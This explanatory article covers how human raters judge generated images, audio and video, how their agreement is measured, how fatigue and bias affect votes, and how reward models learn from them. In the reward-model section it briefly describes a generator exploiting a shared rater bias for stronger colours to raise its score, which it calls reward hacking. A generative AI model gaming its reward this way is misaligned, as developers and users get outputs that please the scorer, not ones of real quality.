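# The reliability of human preference judgments of images, audio and video

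## How raters compare media outputs and how their agreement is measured

A generative model for images, speech, music or video produces an output from a prompt, usually a line of text. Developers ask people to judge the outputs because most prompts have many acceptable results and no answer key to check them against. A rater, who may be a paid worker, a volunteer, an expert or an anonymous website visitor, scores an output or says which of two is better. Developers use these judgments to rank competing systems and to train reward models, which predict human judgments and can score far more outputs than people could.

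Developers have to check automatic measures against human judgments. For years, the usual automatic measure for music was the Fréchet Audio Distance, which compares a collection of generated recordings with a collection of real ones. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) cites evidence that it tracks listeners' preferences only weakly. Evaluation therefore depends heavily on human judgments being reliable and valid. A judgment is reliable if the same rater would give it again next week, or if another rater would give it today. It is valid if it measures what the developer wanted to know. For example, if listeners always prefer the louder of two clips, their judgments are highly reliable but not valid as a measure of musical quality.

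### Scoring one output, or choosing between two

Broadcasting engineers standardised both rating tasks long before text-to-video generators existed. ITU (2023), a standard from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, describes a single-stimulus method and a comparison method. In the single-stimulus method, a viewer typically sees a grey screen for three seconds, the picture or clip for ten, and grey again for ten. The viewer then grades the picture or clip from 5 (excellent) to 1 (bad), and the average grade across viewers is the mean opinion score (MOS). In the comparison method, the viewer sees two pictures or clips and rates the second on a scale from "much worse" to "much better" than the first. Developers of generators usually simplify this to pairwise comparison, in which the viewer only chooses the better of the two, sometimes with a tie allowed.

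Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, warn reviewers that MOS values from separate listening tests can't be meaningfully compared, because each score depends on what else the listeners heard. ITU's video standard describes a four-laboratory experiment that found a similar effect with pictures. Viewers tended to mark a given picture lower when most of the material had only slight faults, and higher when most of it was badly damaged. The laboratories also found context effects in a comparison method, although the strongest appeared in a method where viewers grade each picture after seeing an undamaged original.

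Raters also use the scale differently. One may give a 3 to an output that another, who thinks it equally good, gives a 4, so an average score reflects raters' habits as well as the output's quality. Choosing between two outputs avoids this problem, since a strict rater and a lenient one can still pick the same winner. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods by giving both tasks to the same people. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories of Chinese painting, scored 150 paintings on five aesthetic dimensions and also compared them in pairs. Agreement among the experts' rankings, measured by Kendall's W (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings), was 0.795 for rankings built from comparisons and 0.697 for rankings built from scores.

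The experts made about twelve comparisons for every score they gave, so the comparison rankings were based on far more data. Zhao and colleagues report that the comparisons kept their advantage in a control with equal numbers of judgments. However, the comparisons gave an order without an absolute level, so a winner might be a masterpiece or merely the less bad of two failures. To recover a scale, the researchers had to go back to the paintings whose scores the experts had closely agreed on.

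The answer options also affect how votes can be interpreted. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) describes a test in which listeners compared two processed versions of one utterance and could answer "no preference", an option that the relevant ISO standard omits. Without this option, an even split of votes could mean either that listeners heard no difference or that they heard one but preferred different versions.

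### Comparing things that take time

Two images fit on one screen, so a rater can look back and forth between them and recheck details without having to remember anything for more than a moment.

Raters have to hear audio clips one after the other, because clips played together mask each other, so they compare the second clip with a memory of the first. ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015) calls medium- and long-term memory for sound unreliable, and tells experimenters to let listeners switch between clips almost instantly, with a fade of about 40 milliseconds. This works when the clips are two versions of one recording, because the listener can jump from a cymbal stroke in the first to the same stroke in the second. Two songs generated from one prompt have no matching moments, so someone choosing between two three-minute songs has to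 rely on the kind of memory that the standard tries to avoid. The order of clips can also bias raters towards the first or the second. ITU's video standard has each clip take each position equally often, which cancels this bias over many votes but does not remove it from individual votes.

Experimenters can show two videos side by side or one after the other. *Streaming across viewing conditions* (2026) describes an experiment in which two versions of the same footage played at once on two displays, in a loop and without a time limit, and viewers could switch to a reference version whenever they liked. The experiment used pairwise comparison instead of direct scoring because it is easier for non-experts and more sensitive. Generated videos, however, usually differ in content, including where the action is, so a rater who follows one closely misses part of the other when both play at once.

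Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *To Slide or Not to Slide*, had 20 people compare pairs of 360-degree videos using five viewing tools. Many participants liked having both videos in view because they had less to remember and worried less about missing something. When objects moved fast or the task called for counting, they went back to watching one video at a time. Average accuracy ranged from 64% to 75% across the tools, with no significant difference. With so few participants, this is weak evidence that the layout makes no difference. 360-degree videos are also harder to follow than flat clips, because the viewer has to turn to find the action.

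### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It overstates their reliability, because two people who answer at random also agree some of the time.

Suppose two raters each judge 100 pairs of images, with one image in every pair from a new system and the other from an old one. Both choose the new system in 70 pairs and the old one in 10. They disagree in the remaining 20, ten in each direction. Raw agreement is 80%. Each rater chose the new system 80 times, so two people who guessed in those proportions would agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement above this chance level and divides it by the largest amount possible:

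κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The chance level depends on how the analyst labels the answers. If the software randomizes which side each output appears on and the analyst records "left" and "right" instead of "new" and "old", each rater picks left about half the time. With the same votes, the chance level then falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.60.

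Raw agreement is often much higher than agreement corrected for chance. *LabInstruct* (2026) reports that four raters, answering checklist questions about generated videos of laboratory procedures, agreed in 80.7% of cases on average, with a kappa of 0.57. These figures imply that the raters would have agreed in about 55% of cases by chance alone.

A majority among three raters choosing between two options is not evidence of agreement, because at least two of them must choose the same option. Raters choosing at random would even be unanimous a quarter of the time. If they can also call a tie, three raters choosing at random would still reach a majority 78% of the time. The share of comparisons on which all three agreed, or a kappa, is more informative.

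Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two fixed raters. Fleiss' kappa handles larger groups, and as *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) explains, different people may judge different items as long as every item gets the same number of judgments. Both treat answers as unrelated categories, so a 4 against a 5 counts as much disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and the analyst decides how much weight to give each kind of disagreement. *Rating Roulette* (2025) notes that it accepts any number of raters, missing ratings and any type of scale. The choice of statistic affects the result. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a chatbot's text answers, Fleiss' kappa was lower than alpha on the same scores because the raters often chose neighbouring grades.

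The intraclass correlation (ICC) is used for numerical scores. It is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs rather than from differences between raters or inconsistent scoring. An analyst can compute it for one rater or for the average of several, and it is always higher for the average when raters agree at all.

These statistics don't show how researchers chose the items, which can matter more than the formula. For *UVE* (2025), a set of video comparisons, researchers told annotators to judge only the pairs they felt sure about and discarded the rest. A later check found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.803, which describes agreement on easy pairs. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025), only one rater saw each pair of images, so the researchers computed alpha over the ratings of each model instead. This can show whether raters tend to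 favour the same models, but not whether they would agree about a given pair.

### One rater and the average of many

Low agreement between individuals does not make their average worthless. If each rater's score contains the quality of the output plus some personal noise, the noise partly cancels as raters are added. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the result. With r for the reliability of one rater and k for the number of raters,

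reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

The formula assumes that the raters are interchangeable and that their errors are independent.

*ParsVoice* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Faili and Shakery, 2025) shows how much averaging scores across listeners can raise reliability. The researchers adapted a text-to-speech model to Persian and had native speakers score 90 synthetic clips from 1 to 5 on how natural they sounded, how closely the voice matched a reference speaker, and how well the speech matched the written text. The analysis kept 22 listeners, about seven for each clip. Alpha for naturalness was 0.418, which many readers would take as a sign of a failed test. With r = 0.418 and k = 7, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 2.926 / 3.508, or 0.83, for the average score. The researchers' own estimate, from a statistical model that separates the effects of clips and listeners,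 was 0.819.

| Criterion | Alpha between listeners | Spearman–Brown, seven listeners | Estimate in *ParsVoice* for the average | Listeners needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.418 | 0.83 | 0.819 | 13 |
| Match to the text | 0.368 | 0.80 | 0.808 | 16 |
| Similarity to the speaker | 0.146 | 0.54 | 0.591 | 53 |

The last column gives k, calculated from the same formula. Seven listeners are nearly enough to order the clips reliably by naturalness, but ordering them by similarity to the speaker would take more than fifty.

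Part of the noise in such a test arises because some listeners score more leniently than others. In the Persian study, male listeners gave an average of 3.76 for naturalness and female listeners 3.46. Only about a third of the panel heard any one clip, so its score depended partly on which listeners heard it.

The Spearman–Brown formula can also estimate the reliability of a single rater from that of an average, which helps when a paper reports only the higher figure, for the average. *MSBench* (2026), a test of text-to-video systems, reports an ICC of 0.68 for the average of five raters on aesthetics, its lowest figure for agreement on taste-dependent qualities. This implies a reliability of about 0.30 for a single rater. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) reports both kinds of figure for its video scores, an alpha of 0.744 for a single rater and an ICC of 0.936 for the average, and the formula predicts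 this difference for about five raters. The researchers calculated both figures after collecting extra ratings wherever the first raters had disagreed, so both are probably higher than a single round of rating would give.

### Error, bias and taste

Averaging works only on the part of the disagreement that is random, and raters go wrong, or differ, in other ways.

Random error is the variation in one person's answers to the same question. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reports a test in which one rater scored a set of images twice, six months apart. The two rounds agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.54, which penalizes large differences more than small ones. Most changes were of a single grade. The paper attributes them to shifts in the rater's sensitivity to errors of representation, since the images themselves were not ambiguous.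 Other raters might be more or less consistent, but raters who agree only moderately with themselves cannot be expected to agree strongly with each other.

A shared bias pushes all raters the same way, so adding more raters will not expose it. For example, Cooper and colleagues caution that playback volume affects how natural the speech sounds, so a system with louder output can win a listening test without better speech. Matching the volume will expose this bias. Comparing ratings from a different group of people also sometimes helps. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, whose raters were all AI researchers, compared part of its data with ratings by college students and found kappas between 0.34 and 0.70, depending on the quality being rated. Such a comparison can reveal biases specific to a profession, but not those that students and researchers share.

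Two listeners may also disagree because their tastes in music differ, even if both are perfectly consistent and hear every detail. Modrzejewski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report disagreement as a finding, and note that low agreement does not by itself invalidate a comparison between systems.

### What a reward model makes of them

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns choices into scores. It gives each output i a score θᵢ and sets the probability that a rater prefers i to j at

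P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(θⱼ − θᵢ))

Two sides with equal scores have an even chance of winning. A side that leads by 1 point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2 points wins 88% of the time. *MSBench* ranks 14 video systems this way from 600 judgments, counting a tie as half a win for each side. In a reward model, a neural network computes the score from the prompt and the output, and training adjusts the network until the predicted probabilities fit the votes. The network can then score outputs that no rater has seen. What it learns depends on the kind of disagreement in the votes.

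Take random error first. Let p be the probability that a careful rater would prefer output A to output B, and suppose that raters press the wrong button, or stop paying attention, at a rate e that flips the vote. A vote for A now arises when the rater prefers A and does not flip, or prefers B and does:

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

With a true preference for A of p = 0.70 and an error rate of e = 0.20, the observed share is 0.62. A still wins, as it does at any error rate below one half, but its lead in Bradley–Terry points falls from 0.85 to 0.49. Larger leads shrink more. A true preference of 0.95 becomes an observed share of 0.77, and the lead falls from 2.94 points to 1.21. At this error rate, no output can appear to win more than 80% of the time. With enough votes the order still comes out right, but in the first example a developer needs about three times as many votes as with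 error-free raters to establish that A is ahead.

Random error also means that an automatic scorer can match human choices more often than raters match each other. In *MSBench*, one rater's choice predicted another's in 77.0% of cases, excluding ties, while the best automatic score matched 67.1% of human choices. If every rater sided with the majority 87% of the time, two raters would agree in about 77% of cases (0.87² + 0.13²), but a scorer that always chose the majority's favourite would match 87% of the votes. The 77.0% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 74 comparisons between raters, but the best possible scorer always does at least as well as one rater predicting another.

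Collecting more votes does not correct a bias that all raters share. Suppose image A is better than image B by 0.5 points on the qualities the developer cares about, but B has stronger colours, which add 0.9 points to its appeal for every rater. The votes then reflect a net gap of −0.4, and A wins only 40% of the time. With 100 votes, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, which leaves some doubt about the order. With 10,000 votes, it is about one point, so the extra data increase confidence in the wrong order. Agreement statistics do not reveal the bias and may even improve because of it. For two images of equal quality, the preference for stronger colours alone would raise agreement between raters from 50% to 59%. A generator trained on the resulting scores can score higher simply by adding colour, which is one form of reward hacking.

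Averaging votes across raters hides differences in taste. If half of the listeners love track A and dislike track B, the other half feel the reverse, and everyone finds track C tolerable, C can still win the most votes. For example, if the first half pick C over A 18% of the time and the second half do so 92% of the time, C wins 55% of the votes against A and, by symmetry, 55% against B. A reward model that gives each track a single score ranks C first, although it is nobody's favourite, and a generator trained on that score will make more music like C.

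The votes alone may not show whether raters are inattentive or divided. Suppose A wins 58% of its comparisons with B. This could happen if every rater leans towards A with a probability of 0.70 but flips 30% of the votes through inattention. It could also happen if 60% of raters choose A nine times out of ten and the other 40% choose B nine times out of ten. In the first case, the developer should collect more votes or better ones. In the second, the developer should stop looking for one score. Asking the same raters again would distinguish the two cases, because inattentive raters would repeat their own answer only 51% of the time and divided raters 82%. This test isn't possible with a dataset that has a single vote for each pair.

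## Long rating sessions: fatigue and divided attention

The calculations above used one fixed error rate for each rater. A real rater may judge hundreds of outputs in a day, and the last judgments may differ from the first. People tend to call all such changes fatigue, although they have different effects. A rater's scores can drift, so that the same clip gets a slightly higher or lower score late in the session. The scores can also become noisier without changing on average. Or the rater can stop judging and answer automatically, for example by pressing one button many times in a row.

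A drift in level is the easiest problem to deal with. Suppose a rater's scores rise steadily by 0.3 points over a session. If the experimenter plays all of system A's clips in the first half and all of system B's in the second, B gains an undeserved 0.15 points. Playing the clips in random order removes this advantage on average. Pairwise comparisons mostly avoid the problem because the rater judges both outputs within a few minutes, so the drift adds about the same amount to each.

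Randomizing the order of pairs does not remove noise, but experimenters can detect a rise in it by showing some pairs twice early in the session and others twice late, then comparing how often the two answers match. A rater who has a firm preference on every pair but chooses the wrong item by mistake 5% of the time will give the same answer twice for about 90% of repeated pairs. If the error rate rises to 20%, the answers will match for only 68% of them.

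Raters who answer automatically can add noise or bias. If a rater always presses "left", this adds noise when the software randomizes the sides, but if the software always shows one system on the left, it biases the results toward that system. On a rating scale, two raters who press 4 for every clip agree perfectly, so raw agreement can rise even as the scores lose all information about the clips.

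### Experiments on long sessions

*Effects of Test Duration in Subjective Listening Tests* found that listeners' ratings rose by a small but statistically significant amount towards the end of a long test. The listeners rated short examples of environmental sound textures (steady background sounds such as rain) synthesized by several competing algorithms. A second test, with recordings of wind noise inside cars, showed a similar effect. The researchers suggest that listeners got used to the artifacts.

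If that explanation is right, the drift does more harm than a uniform rise in ratings would. Listeners who stop noticing a metallic ring become more generous to clips that have it, but have no reason to become more generous to clean ones. If the ring puts an output one Bradley–Terry point below a clean rival, the clean output wins 73% of the time. If habituation halves that penalty, the clean output wins only 62% of the time, and randomizing the order does not restore the difference. An experimenter could test the explanation by playing both clean and faulty clips early and late in the session. A larger rise in ratings for the faulty clips would suggest habituation, while equal rises would suggest a general drift.

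Exam scores, unlike preference judgments, can be checked against a correct answer. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, published in *Language Testing*, followed 72 raters as they scored about 14,000 recorded answers to four speaking tasks from the TOEFL iBT English test. Of these answers, 5,446 already had an assigned "true" score, so the researchers could count errors as well as disagreements. Each rater worked one of four schedules, which differed in total scoring time per day and in session length. Accuracy was high overall. On average, raters with shorter days or shorter sessions were more productive, accurate and consistent. Accuracy and consistency were both highest with a six-hour day split into three two-hour sessions.

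Even two hours is a long time to listen to answers to the same few questions, and shorter sessions than those in the four working patterns compared might have produced better results. The raters also applied a fixed standard to each answer. Someone choosing between two songs has no such standard to rely on when concentration fails, so fatigue may affect preference votes more than it affected the exam ratings.

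*The Impact of Test Duration on User Fatigue and Reliability* (Schatz, Egger and Masuch, 2012) reports three laboratory studies in which people graded the quality they experienced in a mix of audio, video and web tasks under different network conditions. The researchers measured fatigue with a questionnaire, blink rate and electrocardiograms. After 90 minutes of active testing, participants showed measurable signs of fatigue, but their quality gradings were still reliable. The researchers recommend 90 minutes as the limit for comparable laboratory tests.

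The mixture of tasks may have helped by giving people more variety than a rater gets from 90 minutes of similar ten-second clips. Still, the finding means that how tired raters feel doesn't necessarily reflect how well they rate. In *Streaming across viewing conditions*, 30 volunteers made 25,762 pairwise comparisons, nearly 860 each, over up to four sessions. They took a break of 5 to 10 minutes after every 25 minutes and could press a key to ask for more. None reported significant fatigue, which suggests the schedule was tolerable, but checking whether their later choices were as consistent as their earlier ones would require repeated pairs.

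### Automatic answering over ten weeks

The most detailed record of raters changing over time comes from text rather than images or sound. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students who were native speakers of Setswana labeled the sentiment of 3,565 Setswana tweets. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa that treats every label as equally likely by chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. This decline isn't visible in the figure for the whole dataset, 0.76, which is in the range researchers conventionally call excellent.

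Over the same period, the average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, and runs of five or more became more common. The paper interprets this as a shift towards automatic answering.

Longer runs alone are weak evidence, because they also depend on the mix of tweets. If a careful rater meets labels in random order, with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected length of a run is

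1 / (1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …))

If the tweets are in random order and the three labels are equally common, runs of the same label average 1.5 tweets. With the mix in the final dataset, about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, the average is 1.62. A batch with 60% neutral, 25% negative and 15% positive tweets would average 1.8 even if the raters were just as careful. The differences between the raters are stronger evidence of declining care, because all three labelled the same tweets. Run length rose steadily for two of them, with the increase concentrated in the batches where agreement fell most. The third rater's increase was weaker and less regular.

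The raters also sped up, but speed did not predict agreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. Most of the speedup came between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. The sharpest fall in agreement, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches, after speed had levelled off. The raters took about as long to label tweets that all three agreed on as tweets that split them. A rule that discards fast answers would therefore have missed the problem.

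The time between the first and last rater's label for the same tweet was the best predictor of agreement. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute, 0.80 when they did so within a day, and 0.65 when more than a day separated them. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that raters who work at the same time have a similar state of mind and similar ideas about borderline cases. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of delay. The average gap was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the last, as the students fitted the work around deadlines and tests, so anything else that changed between batches could also have affected agreement. Raters working in the same minute may also have talked to each other, which would help explain near-perfect agreement on a task where the line between negative and neutral is often unclear.

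The researchers could examine all this because their software logged who submitted each label and when. Analysts need the same records to look for time-on-task effects in a preference dataset for images, music or video. If the published file holds only the prompt, the two outputs and the winner, they cannot tell a rater's first vote from the five-hundredth.

### What the standards require

ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), a broadcasting standard for single-stimulus and comparison tests, limits a session to half an hour. The first session starts with about five dummy clips and each later one with about three, so that viewers can settle into the scale. The experimenter discards the scores for these clips. The remaining clips come in random order, arranged so that tiredness and adaptation balance out between sessions, and some may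 recur in a later session to check consistency. Viewers take tests of visual acuity and colour vision beforehand, and they see training examples that cover the same range of faults as the test but use different pictures.

The standard includes a procedure for removing unreliable viewers afterwards, for panels of fewer than about 20 non-experts. It flags every score that lies unusually far from the panel's average for that clip, usually by more than two standard deviations. It removes a viewer if more than 5% of their scores are flagged and the flagged scores are split roughly equally between too high and too low. If 10 of a viewer's 100 scores are flagged, the viewer is removed if six are too high and four too low, but kept if nine are too high and one too low. The procedure therefore removes erratic viewers and keeps those who are merely generous or strict. Because it assesses the session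 as a whole, it may miss someone who judged well for twenty minutes and then guessed for ten.

The relevant standard for video on computers, phones and streaming services is ITU-T P.910. According to Pinson's *History of ITU-T Rec. P.910 and P.913* (2025), it has absorbed two related standards, one for audiovisual tests and one for newer displays, while the television standard serves broadcasters. The current edition, ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2026), replaced the October 2023 edition. It was approved on 29 July 2026 and is in force in prepublished form. ITU posted the new text in August but restricted access to users of TIES, its document service for members, so the latest public version is the 2023 edition.

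According to a summary by Fora Soft, a video software company, ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023) recommended limiting each person's participation to an hour and a half, with no more than an hour spent rating, and called for frequent breaks if a test ran longer. It required at least 24 raters per clip in a controlled setting and 35 elsewhere, counted after screening. Experimenters had to answer questions about the procedure before the session, not during it, and could not suggest that the worst training example deserved the lowest grade. The document's table of contents also lists a method that subtracts each rater's bias from the scores and gives more weight to consistent raters. This separates a rater's tendency to score high or low from their inconsistency. But if the analyst computes only one bias and one weight per rater for the whole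 test, the method doesn't correct for changes in a rater's scoring during the test.

The two standards allow different amounts of rating time, and researchers do not always keep to the stricter one. *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Rendered Human Avatar Videos* (2024) followed the television standard's single-stimulus method, but its sessions lasted 40 to 50 minutes, each with 120 clips of 14 or 15 seconds. The researchers held the two sessions more than a day apart to limit fatigue. Given the results of Schatz and colleagues, sessions of this length are probably acceptable in a laboratory. The half-hour rule looks more like a cautious convention than a point at which judgments suddenly get worse.

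### Trap questions and what they miss

Developers who collect votes over the internet can't see when a rater has stopped watching, as a laboratory supervisor can, so they use trap questions. *A crowdsourcing approach to video quality assessment* (Naderi and Cutler, 2022) presents an open-source version of the P.910 test for paid online workers, with two kinds of check. A trapping clip looks like an ordinary test video until a message appears in the middle with an instruction to select a particular score. A gold clip has no message, but the experimenter already knows whether its quality is excellent or bad. Each session contains ten ordinary clips, one trapping clip and one gold clip, and Naderi and Cutler recommend keeping it under 15 minutes. Raters can take further sessions, and the software repeats the training every hour.

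The software also tries to replace the laboratory's screening. Raters take a short test of colour vision, then match a picture of a credit card on the screen so that the software can size the symbols for an eyesight test. They also count faint shapes on grey squares to check whether the screen and the room are suitably lit. Naderi and Cutler repeated one laboratory study five times with different online raters, and an average of 71% of submissions passed all the checks. In a sixth test, based on another study, 78.8% passed. The software rejected the rest for reasons including a wrong answer on the gold clip, overlong playback, a failed brightness check and scores that barely varied.

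Such checks work well against raters who never watch the clips, but much less well against those who watch most of them. Suppose a rater guesses on 20% of clips and attends to the rest. On a five-point scale, one guess in five matches the requested score by luck, so the rater passes a single trapping clip 84% of the time. Traps are weaker still in pairwise comparisons, where half of all guesses are right. The rater in the earlier example, who flipped 20% of votes, may have been guessing on 40% of pairs. That rater passes one trap 80% of the time and five in a row about a third of the time.

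Even this assumes that raters pay no more attention to traps than to other items. A written instruction in the middle of a video is hard to overlook, and a rater can obey it while barely looking at anything else. Gold clips are harder to spot, but their quality has to be obvious for the experimenter to know the right answer, so a rater can pass them and still judge close pairs carelessly. Neither check reveals a gradual drift in a rater's scores, because a rater who has become slightly more generous still recognizes a terrible clip. Both also miss biases that all raters share, such as a preference for stronger colours, because a biased rater can still follow instructions. And a rater who has muted the sound can still read an on-screen message.

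### Attention to sound and picture

*Knowing Your Annotator* (Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023) describes two one-minute tests designed with muted and faulty speakers in mind. Raters turned a mouse wheel to follow the changing brightness of a green screen, and then the changing pitch of a tone played over a black screen. Afterwards they watched 30 one-minute clips of shooting games and traced how engaged the player seemed. Ten of the raters were experts who worked in one room with the same equipment. The other ten were crowdworkers using their own devices, chosen as the best performers among 25 recruits.

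Scores ran from −1 to 1 and reflected how often a rater's trace moved in the same direction as the true signal. Experts averaged 0.09 on the visual test and 0.20 on the auditory one, and those who did well on one tended to do well on the other (correlation 0.89). Crowdworkers averaged −0.30 and −0.34, respectively, and their scores on the two tests had a correlation of −0.29. The researchers conclude that online studies need both tests, because some workers may attend more to the picture and others more to the sound.

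As a group, the ten crowdworkers did about equally badly on the visual and auditory attention tests, and all ten fell below the researchers' threshold on the average of the two. The result does not show that crowdworkers often pass a visual attention test and fail an auditory one. The correlation between the ten workers' scores on the two tests was not statistically significant, and with so few people its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.78 to 0.42. The researchers also selected the ten for having the highest averages across the two tests, which pushes the correlation down, because a person who is weak on one test can reach a high average only by being strong on the other.

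Barthet and colleagues also report that the tests predicted with 80% accuracy who would be reliable on the game clips. Ten of the sixteen correct predictions were for the crowdworkers, who all counted as unreliable in both parts. The tests were right for six of the ten experts. This experiment is therefore a weaker reason to include an auditory check than the fact that a visual test cannot detect a muted speaker.

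A rater who sees and hears everything may still give one channel too much weight. The best-known evidence comes from music competitions. According to The Strad, the psychologist Chia-Jung Tsay asked 1,164 volunteers to pick the winners of international competitions from recordings of the finalists. In one comparison, which Live Science describes, 103 professional musicians and 106 novices judged six-second clips of the top three finalists from ten competitions. Some heard only the sound, some saw only the picture, and some had both. Both groups did better than chance (one in three) with silent video, but not with sound alone. Tsay told the Harvard Gazette (2013) that even for professionals "the visual information was overriding the sound".

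Scientific American's *It's what you see at the concert, not what you hear* reports that experts and novices alike did no better than chance when they had both sound and picture. If the picture had overridden the sound, they should have done about as well as the people with silent video. It seems more likely that the sound distracted them from visual cues that would have helped. The "right" answer in these experiments was also the jury's decision rather than an independent measure of musical quality. Silent video may have predicted that decision because what the jurors saw swayed them, or because a musician's movements reveal something about the playing.

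The effect in the original material is real but modest. Chiba, Ozaki and colleagues (2023) describe a direct replication by Mehr and colleagues in 2018, which used nine of the ten original sets of clips. Participants picked the winner 39% of the time from silent video and 30% from sound alone. Mehr and colleagues also ran two further experiments with different clips and a 50% chance level, and counted them as failures to replicate because participants did not do significantly better than chance with silent video. Chiba and colleagues object that Mehr and colleagues did not plot those data and relied on selected statistical comparisons. The dispute matters because participants could do no better than chance with silent video and still do better than with sound alone, and the comparison with sound alone bears on which sense guides the judgment better.

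Tsay's later claim, that people can also identify winning ensembles by sight alone, has held up less well. FORRT's *The vision heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate it, from 2025, and records it as failed.

How much raters rely on picture or sound also seems to depend on what they know. Neuroscience News' *Judging Music* describes experiments with Japanese brass band performances in which musicians who did not play brass relied more on the picture. Brass players judged more accurately by sound alone, and non-musicians showed no clear bias. Raters choosing the better of two generated videos with soundtracks can therefore weigh picture and sound differently. A developer could better distinguish the two influences by asking separate questions about picture and sound, or by giving one group a silent version and another a sound-only version.

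## Generated images: how often raters agree and on what

Raters can look back and forth between two still images, so disagreement about images is less likely to come from forgetting than disagreement about songs or films. It is more likely to come from differences in what raters value or how they understand the question.

### The first large vote collections

In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) started from 10,000 prompts written by real users, each with four to nine generated images. Paid raters scored every image for faithfulness, visual quality and harmlessness, then ranked the images for each prompt by preference. After two months, the researchers had valid rankings for 8,878 prompts, which they split into 136,892 pairs. Two raters ordered a pair the same way 65.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with one another 71.2% of the time.

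The researchers report that individual raters matched the majority's choice in only 53.9% of cases, which is hard to explain. If two raters agree 65.3% of the time, each should side with the majority about 78% of the time (0.78² + 0.22² ≈ 0.65). The rankings allowed ties, and how the researchers counted them might account for some of the gap.

Pick-a-Pic, another dataset from 2023, contains 584,000 choices by users of a web application, who also wrote the prompts. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) object that anonymous voting makes quality control difficult and that a few prompts dominate the data. Prompts that appear more than 50 times make up 4.7% of the distinct prompts but 34.9% of the choices.

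Wu and colleagues hired 50 raters and seven checkers for their dataset, HPD v2. None had special training in art. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite many of the prompts because users often combine contradictory style words, such as "renaissance oil painting" and "hyper-realistic". In the training set, one rater ranked four images for each prompt. Each ranking yields six pairs, so 107,515 rankings became 645,090 pairwise votes. These votes are not independent, because a rater who misjudges one image can get three pairs wrong. In the test set, ten raters ranked the same nine or ten images for each of 400 prompts. Two raters agreed on 78.1% of the resulting pairs, and a single rater agreed with the average ranking on 85.0%.

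HPD v2's raters agreed much more often than ImageReward's, probably mostly because of the images they compared. Wu and colleagues report agreement for each pair of generators. It ranges from 61.6% to 93.1% and is highest when one generator is much worse than the other. When raters compared images from GLIDE, the weakest generator on the benchmark, with images from the four generators that supplied the training images, agreement was about 92%. When they compared those four with each other, it averaged 65%, almost exactly ImageReward's figure.

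That 65% is also the better guide to agreement in the training votes, which compare only those four generators and some real photographs. With two equally likely answers, it corresponds to a chance-corrected agreement of 0.30. Each training ranking came from one unidentified person, so the votes can't be used to distinguish inconsistency from differences in taste. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty.

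### HPDv3 and Ekphrasis

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) addressed the problem of single votes with a larger dataset, HPDv3, which has 1.17 million comparisons among 1.08 million images. The images come from 16 generators and from real photographs. For most sources, 9 to 19 raters chose between two images made for the same prompt, considering beauty, faithfulness to the prompt and overall coherence. One source, the image service Midjourney, contributed choices that its users had already made among four images, so each still rests on one person's vote.

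The researchers screened their raters with 600 pairs that 20 professional artists had judged. To pass, a candidate had to agree with the artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Someone who guesses would pass only 0.6% of the time, but the test also excludes some careful raters. A person who consistently follows their own taste, and shares the artists' preference on 65% of pairs, would pass only 12% of the time. The researchers then trained their reward model only on pairs with strong agreement. The paper gives the threshold as 90% in one passage and as a "confidence level" above 95% in another. Both steps reduce random error, but they also remove differences of taste and favour easy pairs.

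Ma and colleagues report an average "convergence" of 76.5% for HPDv3 and 59.9% for HPD v2, so HPDv3's raters seem to have agreed more. Convergence can't be the agreement between two raters, though, because Wu and colleagues put that at 78.1% for HPD v2. The 76.5% is therefore not comparable with figures from other papers.

A newer and much smaller study found high agreement without removing pairs on which the raters disagreed. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Ekphrasis, a test of how well language models invent ideas for pictures. To see whether rankings of the written ideas also held for images made from them, the researchers gave ideas from six language models to one image generator. Three raters checked whether each of the 240 images was faithful to its idea, and 179 passed.

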